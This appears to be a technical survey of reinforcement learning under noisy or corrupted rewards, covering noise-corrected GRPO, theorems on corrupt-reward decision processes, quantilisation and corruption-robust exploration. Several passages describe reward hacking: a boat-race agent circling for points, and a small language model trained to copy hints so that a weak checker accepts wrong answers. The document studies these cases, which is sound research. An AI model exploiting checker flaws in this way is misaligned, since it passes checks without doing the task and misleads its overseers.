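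The constant does change the variance, and can increase it. Suppose that the model gets a question right a fifth of the time. The checker then accepts 24% of its answers, and a baseline near 0.24 would keep the weights small. The forward correction instead uses a baseline of 0.8, which raises the average squared weight, a rough measure of the noise in the update, from 0.18 to 0.50. But 0.8 is a good baseline on a question that the model nearly always gets right.

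### When the size of the update matters

The average update already points in the right direction, so a correction can help by changing its size. In the simplest case, where the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, checker noise multiplies the average update by J. At J = 0.5, a run with a fixed number of steps moves about half as far. A larger learning rate would make up for this just as well, though with more noise. Many training runs also use an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales updates by their recent size and so cancels most of a constant factor.

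When training penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, the factor J has a permanent effect on accuracy. With a penalty of weight β, the model that best balances reward against penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) if the checker is perfect and by e^(J/β) if it is noisy. Starting from 50% accuracy with β = 0.25, training should end at 98.2% with a perfect checker and at 94.3% with J = 0.7. Either dividing the rewards by J or multiplying β by J brings the final accuracy back to 98.2%.

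El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that for GRPO with a fixed penalty, the final accuracy is strictly lower under noise. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues, whose main result assumes no penalty. With a penalty, they too find that training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers. But the loss of accuracy can be tiny. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with β = 0.01. By the formula above, even a checker with J = 0.1 would then leave fewer than one wrong answer in 20,000 on a question that started at 50% accuracy. The much larger losses in their experiments must come mostly from something else, and limited training time is the obvious candidate.

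### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues also start from the surrogate reward and encounter the same cancellation. The surrogate works unchanged in Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division. For ordinary GRPO, they replace the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that clean scores would have had. To get it, they take the variance of the corrected scores and subtract the part that the noise should have added. With only five answers per question, this estimate is rough, and the variance can be negative after the subtraction, in which case the algorithm substitutes a small positive number.

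With artificial noise and known error rates, the correction helped in all ten of the Dr. GRPO settings that they tried on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are some of the accuracies:

| p_FP, p_FN | Qwen3-0.6B: uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B: corrected | Llama-3.2-1B: uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
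| 0.3, 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Clean rewards gave 74.3% for the Qwen model and 65.7% for the Llama model. In two of the rows, the Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones. The paper suggests that the correction acts as a regularizer. Alternatively, the clean run may have been badly tuned. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the constant part of the correction, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.43 in the first row. If that factor added 11 points under noise, it might have helped the clean run too.

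The gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code come from a more realistic test, in which existing reward models (networks trained to judge answers) scored the answers. El Mansouri and colleagues had to estimate these models' error rates.

| Task | Reward model | Estimated p_FP, p_FN | Trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216, 0.324 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
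| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216, 0.324 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020, 0.392 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020, 0.392 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS (code) | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530, 0.233 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS (code) | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530, 0.233 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

One comparison in the paper suggests how much such scores vary by chance. For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the surrogate reward with the usual division by its own standard deviation. With the Llama reward model, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, which they take as evidence that the adjusted divisor is necessary. But the two runs use practically the same advantages, according to their own cancellation argument. If so, the 3.7-point difference is mostly luck, and it is larger than the 2.7 points that the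 full correction gained over the uncorrected run. The 6.7-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, but chance could produce most of the others.

### Estimating a checker's error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems, which have known correct solutions. They corrupt half of these solutions by changing numbers or inserting bugs, and count how often the reward model misjudges each half. For GSM8K this gives 747 examples of each kind, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. That is still a relative error of up to 18% to 24% for the two mathematics reward models. A more serious problem is that a reference solution with an altered number may not resemble the mistakes the language model makes in training, and the acceptance rate that matters is the one for those mistakes.

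Cai and colleagues estimate p_FN during training from the model's own answers. Their main checker is a set of rules for comparing final answers, which they assume almost never accepts a wrong one. They send a random tenth of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model trained to spot correct answers that such rules miss. In one run, TinyV overturned 27% of the rejections it checked. If the rules accept 400 answers out of 1,000, that implies 0.27 × 600 = 162 false negatives, and p_FN = 162 / (162 + 400) = 0.29. The program updates this estimate at every step and averages it over time, so the estimate can track changes in the model's answers. However, TinyV's mistakes also affect the estimate, and with 600 rejections even a modest rate of wrongly overturned verdicts would count many wrong answers as correct.

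They then trained four models on mathematics problems with this estimate and the forward correction. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Rules only | Rules plus appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
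| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. Restoring the rewards of wrongly rejected answers, without changing the update, made three of the four models worse. This suggests the gain comes from the changed update rather than from better information about which answers were right.

Besides the correction, the updates also differ in that only the uncorrected runs divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. This may matter a great deal under artificial noise with p_FP = 0.1 and p_FN = 0.2. When all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, a perfect checker rejects them all and the group has no effect. The noisy checker accepts at least one of them 57% of the time, and the division then raises the advantage of a lone false acceptance to +2.65. These updates average out in the long run, but they add a lot of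 noise when the training set is full of hard questions.

That could explain a result that J alone does not. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained with this noise and no correction, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the training, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, the score stayed at about 74%. J was 0.7 here, a level at which Rad and colleagues found that most of the benefit of training remained. An uncorrected run without the division would show how much of the difference is due to the correction, but Cai and colleagues do not report one.

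### How much random error training tolerates

Results on how much reward noise training can tolerate seem contradictory at first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports losses on Python problems of at most about one percentage point with up to 20% noise, and about two at 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues saw one model lose more than half of its accuracy.

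| Experiment | Model and task | What the noise flips | Rate | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | All answers to a question | 40% | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP (code) | All answers in a group | 10% | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP (code) | Single answers | 10% | 90.0 | 86.4 |
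| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Single answers | p_FP 0.3, p_FN 0.4 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Single answers | p_FP 0.3, p_FN 0.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 |

Much of the difference depends on whether the noise flips whole groups or single answers. When it flips every score in a group, each advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so 60% of the signal remains at f = 0.2. A group of wrong answers that are all flipped to accepted still has no effect on training. Flipping single answers at the same rate gives the same average scores, but it makes some answers score higher than others in groups where all should score the same, and it changes the standard deviation for the other answers. In the runs of Plesner and colleagues, 10% noise on single answers lowered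 performance by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 for whole groups.

Whole-group noise is therefore less harmful than noise in individual answers, and a real checker may produce either. A badly formatted fraction affects one answer, while a wrong reference answer affects a whole group. The wrong reference answer also causes the same error every time the question comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new flips on each pass through the data.

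The training set-up also affects scores. El Mansouri and colleagues left out clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. In a short test with p_FP = 0.1 and p_FN = 0.2, restoring clipping raised the uncorrected score from 51.3% to 57.0%, and adding the correction raised it another four points.

The differences between models are still puzzling. The survey's account of Lv and colleagues suggests that Qwen models tolerate noise well and Llama models do not, but the last two rows of the table show the opposite. Some of the difference is probably due to chance. Plesner and colleagues repeated their main experiment with several seeds, but they had only 90 validation problems, and their 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise still runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. They do find a limit to how much noise training can tolerate, since at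 40% noise Qwen3-8B solved 75.6% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 81.4% after clean training.

### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with randomly assigned rewards and reported that scores on MATH-500 rose substantially. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they carry no information and should not improve accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that rewards for correct formatting and even for incorrect answers also helped these models, and that other model families benefited less consistently.

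Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. With a typical cap of 20% on the relative change in a token's probability, an update stops pushing a token of probability 0.9 downwards once it falls below 0.72. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the cap never stops the token from rising. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but the cap cuts off only some of the downward pushes, so the model drifts towards what it already tended to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, this happens to work well in mathematics, so accuracy rises. The equation of Rad and colleagues doesn't include this effect because it assumes steps too small to reach the cap.

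*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but argues that this led Qwen models trained on random rewards to recite memorized answers, because they had probably seen the MATH-500 problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, random rewards did not meaningfully improve performance on ten-step calculations.

Other researchers, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports, attribute the gains to details of the algorithm and of the evaluation, and argue that random rewards do not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. For example, a model may reach the correct answer but fail to put it in the box that the grading program checks. If training happens to fix the format, the model's score rises even if its mathematical reasoning has not improved.

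The question is still open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that Shao and colleagues had occasional good runs without clipping, so clipping may not be necessary for every gain. The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained on mathematics problems, but when trained on WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot conversations, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, another competition set.

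This matters for the experiments above, several of which use Qwen models and MATH-500. If a model's score can rise with a useless checker, a high score with a noisy one is weak evidence that the noise did no harm. A run with a useless checker (J = 0) shows how much the score rises anyway. Rad and colleagues included such a run and found a gain of 0.6 points. Lv and colleagues included one by flipping half of the questions, and according to Gupta and Joshi the model then learned nothing. In those two experiments, at least, the gains at lower noise did come from the checker.

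## Why no agent can overcome arbitrary reward corruption

The surrogate reward works because the designer knows how the sensor errs. Everitt and colleagues studied what an agent can achieve when it doesn't know how the sensor errs or which states give wrong readings. They proved that if rewards can be corrupted without restriction, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. Even under assumptions that make the task much easier, an agent that reasons correctly about probabilities can settle in the worst available state.

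### The corrupt-reward decision process

The model is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states and one addition. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns that true reward into the reading the agent receives:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

Where the sensor works, C_s(r) = r. In the shower, which short-circuits the house robot's sensor, C_s(r) = 1 for every r. The function is deterministic, so a state gives the same reading on every visit, whether or not that reading is correct.

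The agent sees states and reward readings but never the true rewards. It knows only that its environment belongs to a given class, and worst-case regret here means the highest regret across that class.

The boat race fits the same model, although nothing in the game malfunctioned. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress, and the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players by circling in the lagoon. If the true reward measures success in the race, the corruption function raises the observed reward for this loop from 0 to a high value. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later extended the model to other kinds of feedback that an agent can interfere with, such as demonstrations.

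### Every environment has a mirror image

The proof of the impossibility theorem pairs each environment with a second one that looks identical to the agent. Take any environment with true reward R and corruption function C. Its mirror image has the same states and transitions, but its true reward is 1 − R(s) and its corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The reading in state s of the mirror image is then

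C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)),

which is the original reading.

Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 for the shower and 0.9 for baking a cake. In one environment, the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.9 for baking. In another, they are 1 for the shower and 0.1 for baking. A robot that avoids the shower does well in the first environment and badly in the second, and it cannot tell which one it is in because the observed rewards are the same in both.

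A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so it behaves the same way in both environments. Let G be its expected total true reward over t steps in the original environment. The true reward at each step in the mirror image is 1 minus the original reward, so the expected total there is t − G.

Now let M be the highest total that any policy can expect in the original, and m the lowest. The policy that does worst in the original does best in the mirror image, where it collects t − m. The agent's two regrets are therefore:

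- in the original, M − G
- in the mirror image, (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

They add up to M − m, whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest regret that any policy could have in the original environment. Applying the argument to the environment in the class where M − m is largest gives the theorem:

worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × largest possible regret.

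Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

An agent's worst-case regret can be well above the bound given by the factor of one half. Suppose an agent can move to any of n states at every step. All of them give the same reading, but one has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Averaged over the n possible positions of the good state, every policy collects 1/n per step, so for at least one position its regret per step is at least 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 with ten states. Choosing states at random never gives a higher regret than this, even when the true rewards are arbitrary. So in this kind of environment, no agent has a lower worst-case regret than one that ignores its readings and acts at random.

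### A Bayesian agent in an easy environment

The theorem allows every reading to be wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore add two sets of assumptions. One limits the corruption:

- The agent knows that certain safe states give correct readings, for example because they are in a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensor.
- At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

The other makes the environment easy:

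- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never fall into a trap.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more.

The last condition rules out environments where the only good state is corrupt and has an observed reward of 0 like all the others, which would make that state impossible to find.

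Even a Bayesian agent cannot overcome arbitrary reward corruption, although it maximises expected *true* reward. It starts with a prior over the possible environments and updates it using the reward readings, which it treats only as evidence. It then avoids states that it has learned are probably corrupt.

Consider an agent facing five risky states, A to E, of which at most two are corrupt. It visits all five and records the readings below. Three of the worlds that fit these readings are:

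| State | Reading | True reward if no state is corrupt | If A and E are corrupt | If A and D are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Suppose the agent assigns these worlds probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and zero to all others. The expected true reward in E is 0.9 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.936, the highest of the five, so the agent goes to E and stays. If A and E are corrupt, it gets 0.2 per step instead of the 1 available in A. The readings are the same in all three worlds, so further visits don't change the probabilities, and the agent's regret grows by 0.8 per step indefinitely.

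Making the agent more suspicious does not fix this. With probabilities of 35%, 60% and 5%, the expected true reward is 0.52 in E, 0.72 in A and 0.77 in D, so the agent now settles in D. If A and D are corrupt, its regret is again 0.8. An agent suspicious enough to choose A also has a regret of 0.8 if every reading is right. Whichever state the agent settles in, there is a world consistent with the readings where that state is worth 0.2 and another is worth 1.

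The general theorem uses n risky states with rewards evenly spaced from 1/n to 1. The long-run regret per step is then 1 − 1/n, the largest these rewards permit. With a hundred states, it is 0.99. This holds for almost any prior, and also for an ordinary agent that maximises observed reward. The theorem requires at least two corrupt states. In the example, if E alone were corrupt and really worth 0.2, two of the five states would be worth less than 0.3, but the easy-environment condition allows at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 such states. The same check rules out every other lower value for E, so the agent could trust E's observed reward.

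The agent is vulnerable here because it settles on one state, which may be the wrong one. Choosing randomly among states that appear to have high reward (quantilisation) and using reward information gathered from other states can both reduce the regret, under assumptions examined in the next section.

### Are such corruptions plausible?

The no-free-lunch theorem covers corruption that designers may never face, such as a sensor that inverts every reward in every state. Everitt and colleagues largely accept this. They call the theorem unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the readings and the true reward, and they use it as a reason to spell out assumptions. The high-regret theorem, however, requires only two wrong readings, even among a hundred states.

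Assuming that all readings are off by at most a small amount would exclude both standard examples, because the lagoon and the shower give high readings where the true reward is close to 0.

A checker for language models allows an even narrower test of the objection. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assume a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Every rejected answer is then wrong, so the full mirror image is impossible. However, right and wrong can still be swapped among the accepted answers. This swap doesn't change the checker's scores or anything that training computes from them, including the gradients and the model's parameters.

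If a monitor uses this training record to judge whether a particular accepted answer is correct, its probabilities of error before and after the swap add up to 1, so one of them is at least one half. The record alone is also not enough to correct training, because an update that makes accepted errors rarer in one case makes correct answers rarer in the other.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker compared only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending, so the model could pass by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2%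 were correct. Adding a correction based on the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, but those labels came from outside the training record.

A reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the observed return and lowers the true return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about when rewards are hackable. If the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies, roughly one that includes every small variation on some policy, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial and ranks all policies equally. So a designer who writes a slightly wrong reward should expect it to be hackable, though the theorem doesn't establish how much true reward could be lost or whether training would find a policy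 that exploits the error. With a finite set of policies, imperfect but unhackable rewards do exist.

### Does the prior help?

A Bayesian designer need not give an environment and its mirror image equal probability. A designer who thinks inverted sensors are a thousand times rarer than working ones can put that into the prior, and the agent will behave sensibly in nearly all the cases the designer expects. But the agent cannot check whether the designer is right. Two environments that produce the same readings keep the same relative odds however many readings the agent collects, so its choice between them depends entirely on the designer's initial judgement.

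Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a neutral principle such as simplicity cannot supply that judgement in a closely related problem, where an agent tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The agent has to guess both the person's reward function and their planner, the process that turns wants into actions. A chess player who wants to win and plans perfectly makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and always picks the move that is worst for that goal. Turning one description into the other takes only a minus sign on the reward function and another on the planner, so a preference for short descriptions barely distinguishes them. Some even shorter descriptions are useless, such as one in which the person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. The argument is partly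 informal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and it applies only to languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable.

The shortest explanation of a set of reward readings is usually that they are all correct, so an agent with a strong preference for short explanations trusts its sensor. This misleads the agent when it reaches a state where the sensor gives false readings, such as the shower.

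Knowledge of the subject is more useful. A designer knows that standing in water does not clean floors, and a reader who knows the digit-replacement rules can see that a copied hint is wrong. Moya and colleagues' result does not apply to such a reader, who knows more about correctness than can be learned from the checker's scores. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone cannot establish them. If the assumptions are right, a prior that includes them can greatly reduce regret.

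### Is the worst case the right measure?

Under its own beliefs, the first agent in the five-state example has a regret of 0.8 with probability 8% and otherwise none, which averages 0.064 per step. No agent with the same beliefs can have a lower expected regret. It may therefore seem unreasonable to judge the agent by a world to which it assigns a low probability.

Averaging over environments does not remove the difficulty. Over t steps, any policy's total rewards in an environment and in its mirror image add up to t. If the prior gives the two equal weight, every policy averages exactly 0.5 per step, so standing in the shower scores as well as cleaning. The average can differ between policies only if the prior gives an environment and its mirror image different weights, so the result again depends on the prior.

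Everitt and colleagues defend their focus on the worst case with a comparison to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm. Quicksort takes time of order n log n on a randomly ordered list of n items, but order n² on the worst lists. Simple versions are slowest on lists that are already sorted, which are common in practice, so the average over random lists can be a poor guide. Averages can also mislead when rewards are corrupt. One bad state in 25 would hardly affect an agent that wandered at random, but an agent that searches for the highest reading will find a false maximum if there is one.

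A small grid of 25 squares illustrates this. One square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and a goal square had an observed and true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.009. Adding three more goal squares made almost no difference. The experimenters deliberately included a square with a falsely high reward, so the result doesn't show how often real tasks contain one.

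Worst-case regret is therefore a reasonable measure when the agent can search widely and the designer doesn't know where the reward might fail. When the designer has a well-founded prior, average regret is more informative, because worst-case regret gives a one-in-a-million world as much weight as a likely one.

### Why random noise is different

Wang and colleagues say that their convergence theorem for surrogate rewards is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the reward errors follow a confusion matrix. But the crucial assumption is that the learner knows this matrix.

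A perfect sensor's confusion matrix is the identity. In the mirror image, the sensor reports the highest reward as the lowest, the second highest as the second lowest, and so on. Its matrix is also invertible and the same in every state. More generally, when reward levels are evenly spaced, mirroring a matrix reverses the order of its rows. This can change only the sign of the determinant, so the mirrored matrix is invertible whenever the original is. A learner who knew that the same invertible matrix described the errors in every state, but not which matrix, would still face a mirror image of every environment, and the impossibility proof would still hold.

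A learner that knows the matrix can calculate the average true reward from the observed rewards, which rules out the mirror image. Everitt and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, the designer can define an uncorrupted reward, and their negative results do not apply.

Even knowing the matrix does not help in the shower, because the matrix has no inverse there. If all states share one matrix, it is easier to learn, because sensor tests in one place then apply everywhere.

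When the matrix is unknown, majority voting has to treat the most common reading as the true reward. In the shower, the robot reads a false reward of 1 on every visit, so majority voting estimates the true reward there as 1 and counts no errors.

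## Assumptions that make corrupted rewards manageable

The robot cannot use what it observes elsewhere to check its false reading in the shower. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing and show that corruption is much easier to handle when the agent can learn about a state from other states.

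### Checking a state from elsewhere

Under decoupled feedback, the agent in state s receives a reading of the reward in a randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if s′ is not observable from s. For example, the robot might be in the kitchen and ask a person whether showering is useful. Errors depend on where the agent is when it gets the reading. As in the previous section, some states may be safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.

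Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. If an agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, it can believe both values, because either could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in. If it reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) if the second state is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first is. It can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt.

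In general, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state from a safe state or from more than 2q states. At most q of 2q + 1 readings can be wrong, and the right ones all agree, so the majority is correct. The example needed only two readings because they matched. In the previous section's five-state world, with up to two corrupt states, the agent would need to observe each state from five states, so it would have to be able to observe every state from every other.

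The agent also has to reach all these observers. If it can get from any state to any other in at most D expected steps, a random walk will collect all the readings in at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ expected steps. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, this bound is about 21 billion steps, so the proof establishes that learning is possible but gives little indication of how long it takes.

Once the agent knows the true reward, it faces an ordinary learning problem. Existing algorithms can solve it with regret that grows only with the square root of time, so average regret per step approaches zero. Under the same assumptions, the Bayesian agent that settled in a bad state in the previous section also avoids regret that grows in proportion to time. By definition, no policy has lower expected regret under its prior. If its regret grew in proportion to time in any environment that the prior allows,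 exploring first and then running a standard algorithm would eventually give lower expected regret, which contradicts that definition.

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to three ways of teaching an agent what people want:

- Human evaluation fits well, because a supervisor can judge any situation while the agent is back in the laboratory, which is a safe state.
- Stories fit too, since an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe almost anything.
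- Inference from human behaviour is doubtful, because a person's choice mostly reveals the value of nearby states, which may have too few observers.

They illustrate the last case with two states and a camera that, in the second state, always shows the person trying to stay there. The camera may be wrong, and the person wants to leave and succeeds half the time, or it may be right, and the person wants to stay but fails half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations, so an agent that thinks faulty cameras are rare will conclude that the person likes the second state, and will stay there for good.

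The assumption covers faults in the agent's senses but not errors tied to the state being evaluated. A supervisor who wrongly believes that showers clean floors will give the same answer in the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory, so a vote among those answers will not expose the error. Everitt and colleagues accept that mistaken evaluations and irrational behaviour probably need a different analysis. In language-model training, having a trusted checker re-examine some answers is a similar remedy, which also depends on the checker not making the same errors as the first evaluator.

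### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no second source of information can still avoid relying entirely on the highest observed reward. In quantilisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

The guarantee uses the easy-environment assumptions from the previous section, under which at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. With |S| states, at least (1 − δ)|S| are then truly worth δ or more. At most q corrupt states can get onto the list without deserving it, so the chance of picking one is at most q/((1 − δ)|S|). Even if these are worth nothing, the expected true reward per step is at least

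δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

A high δ demands more from each state but shortens the list, which makes each corrupt state more likely to be the one picked. Writing p for q/|S| and x for 1 − δ, the expression equals 1 + p − x − p/x. This is largest when x = √p, where it equals (1 − √p)². No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the bound is 1 − 0.968² = 0.06. Because of the square root, it rises quickly, to 0.19 for 1% and 0.53 for 10%. With two corrupt states in a hundred, the bound is 0.26, whereas the Bayesian agent's worst-case regret was 0.99. In the five-state example, the bound is 0.86, which is worse than the Bayesian agent's 0.8.

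Many learning algorithms sometimes choose actions at random, but this can still lead them mostly to corrupt states. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks any action at random. A softmax agent takes every action with some probability and favours those that look better. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a reward just under 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Both agents rate the 99 actions higher, and even a completely random choice of action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states instead, so it picks the good one half the time.

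Everitt and colleagues tested this in the grid from the previous section, which has one corrupt square. Goal squares are worth 0.9 and empty ones 0.1. The table gives the average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column is the average expected from a uniform choice among the listed squares.

| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Uniform choice |
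|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal squares, the results are close to the prediction, but the top row is odd. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they produce the same list of squares and should give the same result. The scores of 0.133 and 0.049 are too low to be due to chance, so something in the implementation probably favoured the corrupt square. The grid also violates the theorem's assumption that good states are plentiful, which would require about half the squares to be worth 0.5 or more.

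The bound also holds only on average over the agent's random choice. The agent chooses once and stays there, so a single robot either does well or stands in the shower forever. In the grid, the standard deviation between runs was mostly 0.3 to 0.45.

Most tasks don't let an agent earn reward by standing still, so it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues have it choose at random among the best-scoring policies, but require that these candidates earn their reward in separate sets of states. Without this requirement the random choice does not work, because thousands of the policies may pass through the same corrupt state. They also favour policies that draw on many states. The resulting bound is weak when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards, and the procedure takes far too much computation to run. Everitt and colleagues speculate that it would help in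 the boat race, where giving up about 20% of the points would admit many policies that don't exploit the corrupted reward.

A related method, best-of-n selection, has a language model write n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, with normally distributed scoring errors, the error in the chosen answer's score grows without limit as n increases. If the selection is suitably randomised, the error levels off.

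### A budget for corruption

Another approach is to limit how much goes wrong over time, rather than where rewards are wrong. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that plays many episodes. An adversary chooses both the rewards and the transitions in C of them, and the agent does not know C or which episodes are affected.

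Ordinary algorithms are vulnerable to corrupted rewards because they explore early. A few corrupted episodes at the start can make the best action look poor, and the agent may then rarely try it again.

A simple case shows how to prevent this. Suppose that an agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions and knows that the errors add up to at most C. After n tries of an action, corruption can have shifted its average reading by at most C/n, and ordinary chance shifts it by about 1/√n. An agent that allows for both margins will not wrongly discard the best action. It may continue to try a worse one, but only while the two differ by roughly 1/√n + C/n or less. Adding up these losses over T tries gives a regret of about

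2√T + C ln T.

The corruption therefore adds to the ordinary regret of learning instead of multiplying it. Lykouris and colleagues did not achieve this for full decision problems, where their regret bound for T episodes is (1 + C)√T + C², leaving out other factors. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it to √T + C, again without knowledge of C. With a million episodes and C = 1,000, the new bound is 2,000. The old one is about two million, which is uninformative because an agent can lose at most one unit of reward per episode, or one million in total.

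The algorithm runs several learners in parallel, each designed for a different guess at C. A high guess makes a learner robust but slow. A learner whose guess is too low may settle on bad policies, but its reward then falls below its guaranteed level, which the algorithm can detect by comparing the learners. No method can achieve regret fundamentally lower than √T + C. An adversary can make the first C episodes uninformative, so the agent loses reward in proportion to C.

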